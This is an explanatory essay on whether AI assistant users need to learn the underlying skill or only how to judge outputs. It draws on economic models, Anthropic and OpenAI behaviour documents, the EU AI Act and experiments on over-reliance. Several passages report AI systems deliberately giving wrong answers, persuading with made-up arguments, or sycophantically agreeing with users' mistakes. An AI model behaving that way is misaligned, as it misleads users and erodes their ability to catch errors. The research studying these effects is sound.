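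The collapse comes from a feedback loop. When general knowledge declines, learning about one's own situation becomes less useful, so people cut their efforts again and general knowledge declines further. In the model, it can fall to zero only if people respond very strongly to incentives, cutting their effort by more than about 4% when the reward for it drops by 1%. If they do, and the AI's advice is accurate enough, zero is the only level at which general knowledge can settle.

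In a summary of the paper, the MIT Stone Center concludes that governments should temporarily halt agentic AI and then permanently cap its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reply that no company has an incentive to make its own product worse. They prefer the model's other remedy, getting better at pooling what people learn. An assistant could help by turning a programmer's one-off fix into documentation that others can use.

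Kallel and El Louadi also point out that the model's result depends on how strongly people reduce their efforts, which nobody has measured. The number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats and company wikis. Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself, as AlphaFold did by predicting the structures of proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues partly allow for this in an extension of the model. If AI-generated data can replace human effort only imperfectly, the same forces operate, but some knowledge remains even in the worst case.

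The model's equation counts total effort, so a few people who worked very hard and shared their results could replace many who each did a little. The model therefore does not show that everyone has to contribute. Acemoglu and colleagues cannot compare these two cases because they assume that people are all alike. Robbins criticises this assumption, and the absence of overlapping generations, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. A borrower who works out a textbook formula at home adds nothing to shared knowledge, so the argument supports only having enough people who do original work and publish it.

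### Nobody can be expert in everything

Hardwig's point that people must depend on one another's expertise applies to every version of the education view, and neither Bainbridge nor Autor would dispute it. Autor's economic argument even depends on specialisation, because expertise earns a premium only while it is scarce. A society can have experts in every subject when each person is expert in only one or two.

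The harder problem is how anyone becomes one of those experts. Most professionals learned by doing simple tasks under supervision, and these are the tasks an assistant takes over most easily. Autor and Manyika fear that research assistants and surgical residents will lose this chance to learn. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a related model by Ide (2025), in which automating entry-level work can reduce long-term growth because novices no longer pick up unwritten know-how from experts. An individual firm has little reason to prevent this, since a trained employee may leave for a competitor.

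The maker of a spreadsheet can't easily solve the problem, because a trainee accountant and a one-time borrower may type the same request, and only the trainee needs to practise. The software can offer a teaching mode, but trainees have to choose it, and may not when they are busy. Professions and employers can do more, because they know who is in training and can require practice. Pilots, for example, need at least 1,500 hours of flight before they can apply for an airline transport licence. Kallel and El Louadi expect licensing, liability and reputation to keep doctors, lawyers and engineers learning even when machines answer well. People who use an assistant for their own budgets or photographs have no such institution to keep them learning, and how much is worth learning depends on what they want to be able to do.

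## The case for teaching users only enough to judge the result

People who use an assistant for a household budget may have no reason to become accountants, but they can lose money by accepting a wrong figure. Supporters of the judgment view would teach them only to notice when a result might be wrong, so that they check it or ask someone who knows.

### Checking and producing

This view depends on people often being able to check an answer with much less knowledge than they would need to find it. Few people could work out which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to give 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 and 97 do. Solving a hard sudoku may take an hour, while checking a finished one only means looking for repeated digits.

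In these puzzles the check is complete, so an answer that passes must be right. Most everyday checks are partial, so they can expose a wrong answer, but an answer that passes may still be wrong. A traveller can notice that an itinerary leaves only ten minutes between flights and still miss that one of the countries now requires a visa.

For some tasks, checking the result takes as much work as producing it. Someone who asks for a one-page summary of a 200-page report can compare each sentence with the passage it came from, but has to read the whole report to find out whether the summary left out something important. Teaching users to judge the result helps little here, beyond getting them to spot-check the summary and consider how much an omission would matter.

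A borrower who doubts a figure can ask the lender about it, or ask the assistant what it assumed, instead of replacing it with their own. To ask, they need only a reason for doubt, which is much easier to find than the right answer. So Hardwig's warning about laypeople who read up a little and then overrule the experts need not count against teaching users enough to judge the result.

### Checking the loan

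The borrower can check the monthly payment without knowing the loan formula. Dividing $20,000 by 60 gives about $333, which would repay the loan with no interest at all, so the true payment must be higher. Interest at 6% on the full $20,000 would be $1,200 a year, or $6,000 over five years. Adding that to the loan and dividing by 60 gives about $433. The true payment must be lower, because the debt shrinks every month and the interest shrinks with it.

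The correct $386.66 falls between the two limits. So do some wrong answers:

| Monthly payment | The assistant's mistake | Between $333 and $433? | What would expose the mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $386.66 | None | Yes | |
| $1,237.51 | Used 6% as the monthly rate | No | The check |
| $331.46 | Counted 72 payments instead of 60 | No | The check |
| $377.42 | Used 5% a year instead of 6% | Yes | Comparing the rate in the formula with the loan agreement |
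| $384.73 | Put payments at the start of each month | Yes | Knowing that payment dates matter |

A more precise check wouldn't help with the last mistake. The borrower might reason that the debt averages about half of $20,000 over the five years, so the interest should be about half of $6,000. That makes the total $23,000, or $383.33 a month. This estimate is very good, but it is closer to the wrong $384.73 than to the right $386.66, so it would make the borrower more confident in the wrong figure. To catch the mistake, the borrower would need to know that payment dates matter.

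One fact is still far less to learn than the formula, but the borrower has to know that this fact matters. For an ordinary loan, the list of such facts is short: the rate, the number of payments, their dates and any fees. A designer could show them all beside the cell, and the borrower would only have to compare them with the agreement. For a tax return or a course of medicine, the list is much longer, and parts of it change from year to year.

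Tasks resemble the $1,237.51 case when anyone can tell roughly how large the result should be or can see its effect. Nobody needs training to reject a recipe with three cups of salt, a photo edit that gives a relative a sixth finger, or a script that crashes as soon as it starts.

Some results, like the one in the $384.73 case, look just as good whether or not a hidden condition holds. Examples include a tax deduction that ended last year, a dose that suits most adults but not those with kidney disease, a tenancy clause that is valid only in another country, a yearly total that leaves out March, and the code in Compagna's tests that worked but was insecure. Judging results like these takes knowledge of the subject, so the judgment view starts to turn into the education view.

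### When a lesson pays for itself

Whether to teach someone to catch errors depends on how often errors occur, how much they cost and how much the lesson helps. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, and L the cost of an error that nobody catches. Suppose a lesson raises the user's chance of catching an error from d₀ to d₁. Each later use of the assistant then gains, on average,

p(d₁ − d₀)L

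Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, an uncaught error costs $200, and a three-hour lesson raises the user's chance of catching an error from 20% to 70%. The lesson then saves an average of $5 per use (0.05 × 0.5 × $200). If the user values their time at $30 an hour, the lesson costs $90 and pays for itself after 18 uses. If the assistant is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the lesson saves 50 cents per use and takes 180 uses to pay for itself.

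At one use a week, that means about four months at the higher error rate and three and a half years at the lower one. The lower rate is probably more accurate for a standard loan calculation typed into a current assistant.

On these numbers, the judgment view looks better than the education view because its lessons are short. Explaining the division by 60 might take five minutes, or $2.50. Even if the explanation raised the chance of catching an error only half as much, to 0.45, it would pay for itself after one use at the higher error rate and after ten at the lower one.

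The cost of an error can matter more than the error rate. If an uncaught error costs $20,000 instead of $200, the three-hour lesson pays for itself after two uses, even when the assistant is wrong only 0.5% of the time. So it can make sense to train a payroll clerk thoroughly on software that rarely fails.

The formula leaves out several things, including the time that checking takes, and some of them can reverse the answer. At $30 an hour, a one-minute check costs 50 cents, which cancels the whole gain from the three-hour lesson at the lower error rate. People who skip such a check may be acting sensibly.

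The lesson can also cause false alarms. In 1,000 uses at the lower error rate, 5 outputs are wrong, and the lesson helps the user catch 2.5 more of them, which saves $500. Suppose it also makes the user doubt 2% of the 995 right outputs, or about 20. If the user checks each doubt with a ten-minute phone call, the false alarms cost about $100 and the lesson is still worthwhile. If the user overrules the assistant and makes a $200 mistake each time, they cost about $4,000. A little knowledge can therefore badly hurt users who trust their own answer instead of asking someone when they are in doubt.

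The errors may also become harder to see as assistants improve, as Ibrahim and colleagues expect. If the user can catch only 30% of the remaining errors after the lesson, instead of 70%, the gain at the lower error rate falls to 10 cents per use, and the lesson takes 900 uses to pay for itself. d₁ also has to be the share of errors users catch on a busy afternoon, which may be much lower than the share they could catch in a quiz. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether explanations, warnings or forced pauses raise d₁.

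Finally, the formula includes only the skill's value for catching errors. A person willing to pay $90 to understand interest would find learning about it worth that price even if the assistant never made a mistake.

### What users would want on reflection

People value the same skill so differently that it seems natural to let each user decide how much to learn, though what they ask for in a hurry may differ from what they would choose after thinking about it.

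*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the character and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training them. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on it in that way. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude should then supply the code without a lesson.

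There are two exceptions. One is for people who have said they want to improve their own abilities, and the other is for cases where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest. Askell and Carlsmith illustrate the second with a person who relies on Claude for emotional support. Claude can still give the support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

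Some other guidance in the constitution is close to the judgment view. A person who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, it could tell the borrower that the payment depends on the due dates.

OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, and published a new version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document is now organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new version also adds a principle on helping users reach their own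 understanding and decisions.

This goes further towards the education view than Anthropic's standard does, because OpenAI names greater understanding as a goal, while Anthropic sets a condition under which reliance is fine. But a goal this broad doesn't settle much about the loan, since getting the payment figure in a second lets a borrower act for themselves sooner, while a lesson helps them understand more.

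The October 2025 version contains more specific instructions. They are probably still a fair guide, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to assume by default that users' long-term goals include learning and self-improvement. If a conversation seemed to conflict with those goals, the assistant should mention this briefly and then respect the user's decision. But the assistant should also prefer a result that people can use immediately, such as a complete email or code that runs, over one that needs more work. The borrower would therefore most likely get a filled cell under either company's rules.

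Tutoring works differently. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up the assistant as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade pupil and tells it to give hints but withhold the solution. The pupil tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the assistant to keep giving hints, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's. The pupil might well endorse this on reflection, but the assistant doesn't have to work that out, since the developer has already decided. Askell and Carlsmith similarly ask Claude to respect reasonable product decisions by the businesses that build on it. A spreadsheet maker could thus choose teaching or delegation for all its users, and both OpenAI's models and Claude should generally follow that choice.

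The October 2025 version's guidance on dependence mostly concerns personal relationships. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a section, added that month, that discourages emotional reliance on the assistant. The assistant is supposed to help people find their own way through life instead of making decisions for them. One example is a user wondering whether to leave a partner. OpenAI gives no similar example about someone who can no longer build a formula.

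These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o followed an earlier version of the Model Spec in 72% of test cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The tests covered everything from safety to tone, so they don't show how often a model judges correctly whether someone wants a lesson.

### Guessing a considered wish from one request

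The borrower, the trainee accountant and a student with homework due could all type the same question about a loan. If they thought about it, the borrower would probably want the number and the student would probably want to learn the method. The trainee could want either, depending on the deadline.

The assistant may be able to use context to tell these users apart. A file called "Homework 3" or a column of practice problems suggests a student. Memory of earlier conversations can also help, and the latest Model Spec has a new subsection on using such evidence to understand what people intend. The previous version already included an example in which a user who is fed up with their job asks for a resignation letter, having said earlier that they were saving for a home and wanted a stable income. OpenAI wanted the assistant to mention these goals before drafting the letter, and counted writing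 it without comment as a violation.

An assistant that remembers past conversations can make better guesses about a user, but its wrong guesses are more intrusive. Its record may be out of date, because the user may have since found a new job or given up on the house. Even an accurate record can be ambiguous. Someone who asks for the same loan formula eight times may be happy to delegate it, or may be learning only to ask for help, like the student in Liu and colleagues' example.

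The assistant could ask users what they want. Both companies accept this when a request is truly ambiguous, but warn against needless questions. Askell and Carlsmith also don't want Claude to assume too much about what the user "really" wants. A question on the screen elicits what users want now, which is often just to dismiss the question. That may differ from their considered wish, which is what they would say after thinking it over with the relevant facts.

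Those facts are a serious problem for the standard. To decide whether they endorse their reliance, the trainee needs to know whether they will still learn to build loan tables if the assistant builds every one. If they wrongly believe that watching is enough practice, they will endorse something that defeats their own goal. People can also get used to losing a skill. Someone who stopped doing sums years ago may sincerely say they don't miss it, partly because they no longer remember what it was useful for. Asking users what they want therefore cannot replace evidence about what happens to their skills.

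The hardest cases are those where a person's considered wishes conflict. A junior programmer who once told the assistant they want to become good at databases might ask for a finished query an hour before a deadline. Anthropic's exception for people who want to improve supports teaching, but the programmer would surely endorse getting the query today. Anthropic's own example is a person who just wants code, so it doesn't involve this conflict. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples added to the new Model Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

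An assistant can usually avoid guessing whether a user wants to learn the method. It can fill in the cell, state its assumption about payment dates and offer to show the method. The student can accept the offer and the borrower can ignore it. For small uncertainties, OpenAI's 2025 text similarly recommends stating an assumption that the user can correct instead of asking about it. Stating the assumed payment dates also gives the borrower the one fact they can't get by dividing by 60. The assistant could give the junior programmer the query now and offer to go through it on Monday, though the programmer might not accept.

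### When other people bear the risk

The user's wishes can't settle how much an assistant should teach them when a mistake would harm someone else. A bank clerk may not want to understand the software that rejects loan applications, but the applicants have a strong interest in the clerk understanding it.

The European Union's AI Act addresses such cases by placing duties on companies. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include software for assessing creditworthiness or choosing whom to hire. Their makers must design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 4 applies to AI systems more widely. Its original wording, which took effect in February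 2025, required companies to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, given their experience and the setting.

These rules come closest to the judgment view. They call for people who can interpret and reject an output, and none expressly requires an overseer to be able to do the task alone. In medicine, though, an employer may find that only people who can do the task alone are competent to oversee the system.

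The duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed them until December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as credit and hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products EU safety law already regulates. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties on users. The borrower can therefore accept whatever figure the spreadsheet gives, while a bank that uses AI to assess their credit will need a competent human overseer from December 2027.

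## How often people accept wrong answers from an assistant

A person who oversees an assistant, whether a bank clerk or a borrower, can prevent mistakes only by rejecting wrong answers. In recent experiments, people who consulted an assistant usually accepted its wrong answers. But the researchers had the assistant make errors far more often than current products do, so the results don't apply directly to someone using a current product to plan a household budget.

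### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants and hypotheses registered in advance. Participants answered seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

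Participants could choose whether to consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave gave the chatbot hidden instructions to answer about half the problems correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. The people with the chatbot opened it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

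The table gives the share of problems people got right in the first and third experiments. The last two columns include problems where they never opened the chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, without payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

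The 80% figure overstates the damage, because people often reach the same wrong answers without the chatbot. In the first experiment, wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 points. If they affected only the people who opened the chatbot, accuracy among those people fell by about 27 points. So people accepted about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they saw, but they would probably have got only about 27 of those 80 problems right on their own.

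The chatbot was wrong half the time, but its right answers helped people more than its wrong answers hurt them. Averaged over both kinds of problem, people with the chatbot got about 51% right, compared with 46% for people without it.

The chatbot also made people more confident, with an average rating of 77 out of 100 against 65 for those without it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. A borrower who checks only when they feel unsure would therefore get little warning that an answer was wrong.

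The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. This made them less accurate with or without the chatbot, but did not reliably change how selectively they followed it.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. But wrong answers from the chatbot still made them about 19 percentage points less accurate than they were without it, compared with about 12 points for the others. The gap between the two groups may be due to chance, because each person did only one problem without the chatbot. Payment and feedback clearly made people better at the problems, but it's much less clear that they made wrong advice less harmful.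 Shaw and Nave always combined the two, so we can't tell which one helped.

Across all three experiments, people accepted 73% of the wrong answers they looked up. They replaced another 20% with the right answer, and rejected the remaining 7% but still got the problem wrong.

### Surrender or ordinary deference

Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They use "cognitive offloading" only for cases where people keep thinking about the task. They accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person.

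The researchers count every accepted wrong answer as surrender, including those accepted by people who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, or who had already made the same mistake. Their data therefore don't show how much people scrutinised the answers. Participants were somewhat selective, since in the first experiment they rejected 20% of the wrong answers and only 7% of the right ones.

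In the first two experiments, participants got no feedback on their performance, so they had little reason to think this chatbot was worse than the ones they knew. They may have deferred to it as people defer to any source that is usually right. Shaw and Nave argue that feedback should weaken this kind of deference, and that surrender persisted in the third experiment even though participants got feedback. But feedback did reduce surrender, and participants had only six problems with the chatbot in which to learn how unreliable it was.

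The experiments therefore show that people often accept wrong answers and that asking an assistant makes them more confident, but not that they stop thinking. A borrower who accepts a wrong answer ends up with the wrong payment whether or not they thought about it. The distinction matters more for designers, because a prompt to stop and think may help someone who skipped the explanation but probably won't help someone who read and believed it.

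### An assistant with a bad record

People might accept fewer wrong answers if they had time to learn that an assistant is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

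In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how many adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation, grouped by how often it had argued for the right answer in the first four.

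| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | |

When people got feedback, they followed the assistant less if it had been wrong. Without feedback, they followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row about as readily as one that had always been right. The gap between 48% and 38% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance.

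People's confidence in their own answers also mattered. In the first two experiments, the last question was one they were very unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. In the third, it was one they had answered correctly and were on average 95% sure of, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. When the assistant had a perfect record, 67% of the people who had been getting feedback still gave up their right answer. This result is probably the closest of these to everyday use, where an assistant is right many times and then makes a mistake.

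The assistant's arguments seem to account for much of its influence. In the third experiment, 17% of participants who saw only a line stating the supposed correct answer switched to it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. A bare figure in a spreadsheet cell may therefore be easier to resist than a chatbot's explanation, at least for someone who already has an answer, but most borrowers who ask the assistant don't have one.

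People partly noticed the errors without acting on them. In the second experiment, participants rated the assistant that was always wrong as making more errors than the one that was always right, but followed both equally often.

The fourth experiment helps to show whether people defer to AI more than to other sources. Across all five conversations, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. But the human advisers were other participants, who often knew little about the question. The comparison therefore shows that people defer more to a fluent AI than to a poorly informed stranger, but not that they would defer to it more than to an accountant.

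Jones and colleagues told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. Ordinary assistants aren't trying to defend a false position when they make most of their mistakes, so people might find them easier to question. Feedback also varies more outside the laboratory. Users find out about an error at once if it crashes a script, but may not hear for years that a tax deduction they claimed had expired.

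### When people stop saying "I don't know"

The judgment view relies on people recognising that they don't know something and asking someone who does. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this habit in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked participants about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their assistant, the model Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

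In one experiment, people without the assistant declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined only 3%. Another experiment also recorded accuracy. Without payment, the answers divided as follows:

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | 17% | 28% | 55% |
| Assistant available | 1% | 10% | 89% |

Average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. Across all the groups that Marcoccia and colleagues tested for accuracy but did not pay for right answers, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. The assistant therefore led people to give up answers they would have got right, as well as to give wrong answers where they would have said "I don't know".

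Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. When the researchers reminded them of this at every question, people with the assistant declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%. Under the same rule, people without the assistant declined 41% and got 27% right. At these rates, the average person would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with the assistant and about 3 cents without it.

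In the last experiment, the assistant's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines. Without payment, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when they saw no answer. So seeing an assistant's answer made people less likely to say "I don't know" even when they hadn't chosen to consult it.

This counts against the judgment view more than a high acceptance rate does, because someone who no longer feels unsure has no reason to phone the lender. But people should say "I don't know" less often when they have a reliable source. Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed to name the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right about the other films. Participants could not have known that the researchers had chosen questions to make a weaker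 model fail. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

### Agreement that users don't notice

Sometimes the mistake starts with the user. A borrower might ask, "Payments fall at the start of the month, don't they?" An assistant that agrees too readily would say yes and put $384.73 in the cell. Researchers call this excessive agreement with users sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too agreeable.

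In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 university students who knew only the basics of machine learning to fix two faulty programs, each of which trained a model to make predictions. Every student worked on one program with a chatbot that supported their mistaken ideas and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them.

Students achieved an average of 49% of the improvement a full repair would have brought with the corrective chatbot, but only 5% with the agreeable one, which was not reliably above zero. They spent about 47% of their working time over-relying on unhelpful advice with the agreeable chatbot, compared with about 3% with the corrective one.

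The students brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots and followed their advice at similar rates. Relying on the advice therefore helped them with one chatbot and hurt them with the other, and most couldn't tell which was which. Twelve of the 24 noticed no difference, and another five noticed only things like tone or formatting. Some thought they had done worse because they had asked poor questions. The students also rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable.

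The experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Bo and colleagues encouraged students to start with their own theories, which gave the agreeable chatbot more mistakes to support. They also gave both chatbots a list of each student's likely misconceptions, which made the corrective chatbot better at spotting them than an ordinary assistant would be. Students had only about 15 minutes with each chatbot, which left little time to notice a pattern.

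### What changes when errors are rare

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues' assistant was wrong almost always, but the best models got only 2% to 4% of Kelly and colleagues' simple questions wrong on a single try. Researchers use so many errors so that enough participants see them. If an assistant were wrong 3% of the time, only about one participant in five would see any wrong answers in seven problems.

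But the error rate changes what counts as good judgment. Suppose people reject 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones, as they did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Out of 1,000 answers they look up:

| Error rate | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 399 | 101 | 37 |
| 3% | 24 | 6 | 71 |

When half of the assistant's answers are wrong, people seem far too trusting, and about three-quarters of their rejections are correct. When only 3% are wrong, more than nine in ten of their rejections are mistaken. If they replaced those right answers with wrong ones of their own, they would do worse than someone who accepted everything. Accepting nearly every answer can therefore be better when errors are rare and do about as much harm as needless rejections.

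People would probably catch a smaller share of the errors made by a better assistant. In Jones and colleagues' experiments with feedback, more people accepted the next answer from an assistant with a good record, even when that answer was wrong. Bainbridge's point about watching a display where almost nothing happens suggests the same. Laboratory studies may therefore greatly overstate the number of errors that people accept in everyday use while understating the share. Even if people accepted 95% of the errors from an assistant that was wrong 3% of the time, they would accept about 29 wrong answers in every 1,000, compared with 399 at the higher error rate.

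The stakes in these experiments were also tiny. Payments of 10 or 20 cents changed behaviour somewhat, but nobody knows how much more people would check if their own rent depended on the answer. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants the same. This was necessary to measure the assistant's effect, but it meant that participants weren't allowed to search for the answer or ask someone else. Borrowers can do both, but these experiments can't show how often they would.

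### What field evidence would add

Software companies could study ordinary use by asking experts to grade a random sample of their assistants' answers, then comparing how often users kept the wrong ones and the right ones. This would measure the error rate and over-reliance during tasks that users had chosen themselves. The samples would have to be large. To find 100 wrong answers, the experts would have to grade about 3,300 answers at a 3% error rate, or 20,000 at 0.5%. Users would also have to consent to experts reading their work.

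Usage records alone would not show why a borrower left a wrong figure in the cell. The borrower may believe it, have stopped caring about the loan, or have already written the right figure elsewhere. Researchers would need to follow up with some users to find out whether they checked the answer, who eventually noticed the mistake and what it cost. An 80% acceptance rate in the spreadsheet could lead to very little harm if most borrowers compare the figure with the lender's offer before signing, but it would be much more worrying if they sign first.

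## Whether knowing the subject protects users from over-trust

An accountant would probably notice that $384.73 is based on the wrong payment dates. The education view's safety argument depends on cases like this, where someone who knows the subject catches an error that other people miss. The experiments on reasoning problems and film trivia can't test that argument, because hardly anyone in them was an expert. Other studies compare people who know more with people who know less. In most of them, the more knowledgeable people accept fewer wrong answers, though sometimes only slightly fewer. In some of them, they also reject more right answers.

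### Tutors and non-tutors

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. They counted praise as effective if it credited the student's effort on something specific, so "good job" did not qualify. Everyone read a short guide and then judged 100 pieces of praise, 20 alone and 80 with a verdict from GPT-4. Chen and colleagues arranged for 80% of the verdicts to be right.

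| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers alone | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Right answers with the assistant | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 70% | 80% |
| Right verdicts rejected | 18% | 11% |

The non-tutors did better with the assistant because they followed it more often and it was usually right. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 80% and beaten both groups.

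The acceptance rates include mistakes people would have made anyway. Working alone, both groups misjudged just over half of the items the assistant got wrong. The tutors resisted bad advice better. Wrong verdicts raised their error rate on those items by about 18 percentage points, compared with 26 for the non-tutors. But the tutors gained less from good advice, which cut their error rate by 7 percentage points, compared with about 12 for the non-tutors.

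The tutors were no more accurate than the non-tutors when both worked alone, so they were hardly experts at this task. They may have just been more willing to trust their own judgment. They were also much younger (22 on average, compared with 39), which could have affected how they treated the assistant.

### Skilled quiz players

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 skilled quiz players. They had between one and more than seven years of experience in competitive quizzes, and some had appeared on national game shows. The players worked in nine teams. On each question, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then gave a final answer. The question writers set out to exploit the known weaknesses of both people and AI.

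The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A suggestion picked at random from the two would have been right 59.4% of the time, so the teams added a lot by choosing well. When a team started with a wrong answer and could have taken a right one from the AI, it failed to do so 3.9% of the time. When it started with a right answer, it switched to a wrong suggestion 1.7% of the time. These rates aren't comparable with the tutors' 70% and 18%, which also include mistakes that people made without the assistant's influence.

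The teams missed little good advice partly because they often had no firm opinion of their own. In about half the cases they had no answer or weren't confident in it, and they then took an AI answer 96.3% of the time. When they were confident and wrong, they missed right advice 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% when they were unsure. If one of the two AI systems agreed with their wrong answer, they missed the other system's right answer 64.5% of the time.

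Gor and colleagues found that strong teams in a contest tended to ignore correct AI suggestions and weak teams tended to accept wrong ones, while middling teams struck the best balance between these errors. In another part of the contest, teams could silence an AI teammate that kept answering wrongly. Eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so, and the exception was a strong team that silenced its AI teammates too readily. Nine teams are too few to establish a pattern, and the contest included no novices for comparison.

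The players also got better at using the AI. When the two systems disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% later. They presumably didn't learn that much trivia in a few hours, so they must have learned which systems and explanations to believe.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In medicine, researchers can compare people whose skills are years of practice apart. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

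| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is the best evidence here for the education view. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to rate the mammogram correctly, though they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. They did not reject more good suggestions than the inexperienced radiologists did.

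Doctors can also underuse an assistant. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of 50 physicians a language model alongside their normal resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a gap that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with the model therefore missed most of the help it could have given, though they may have written poor prompts rather than rejected good answers.

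*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested the opposite error. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

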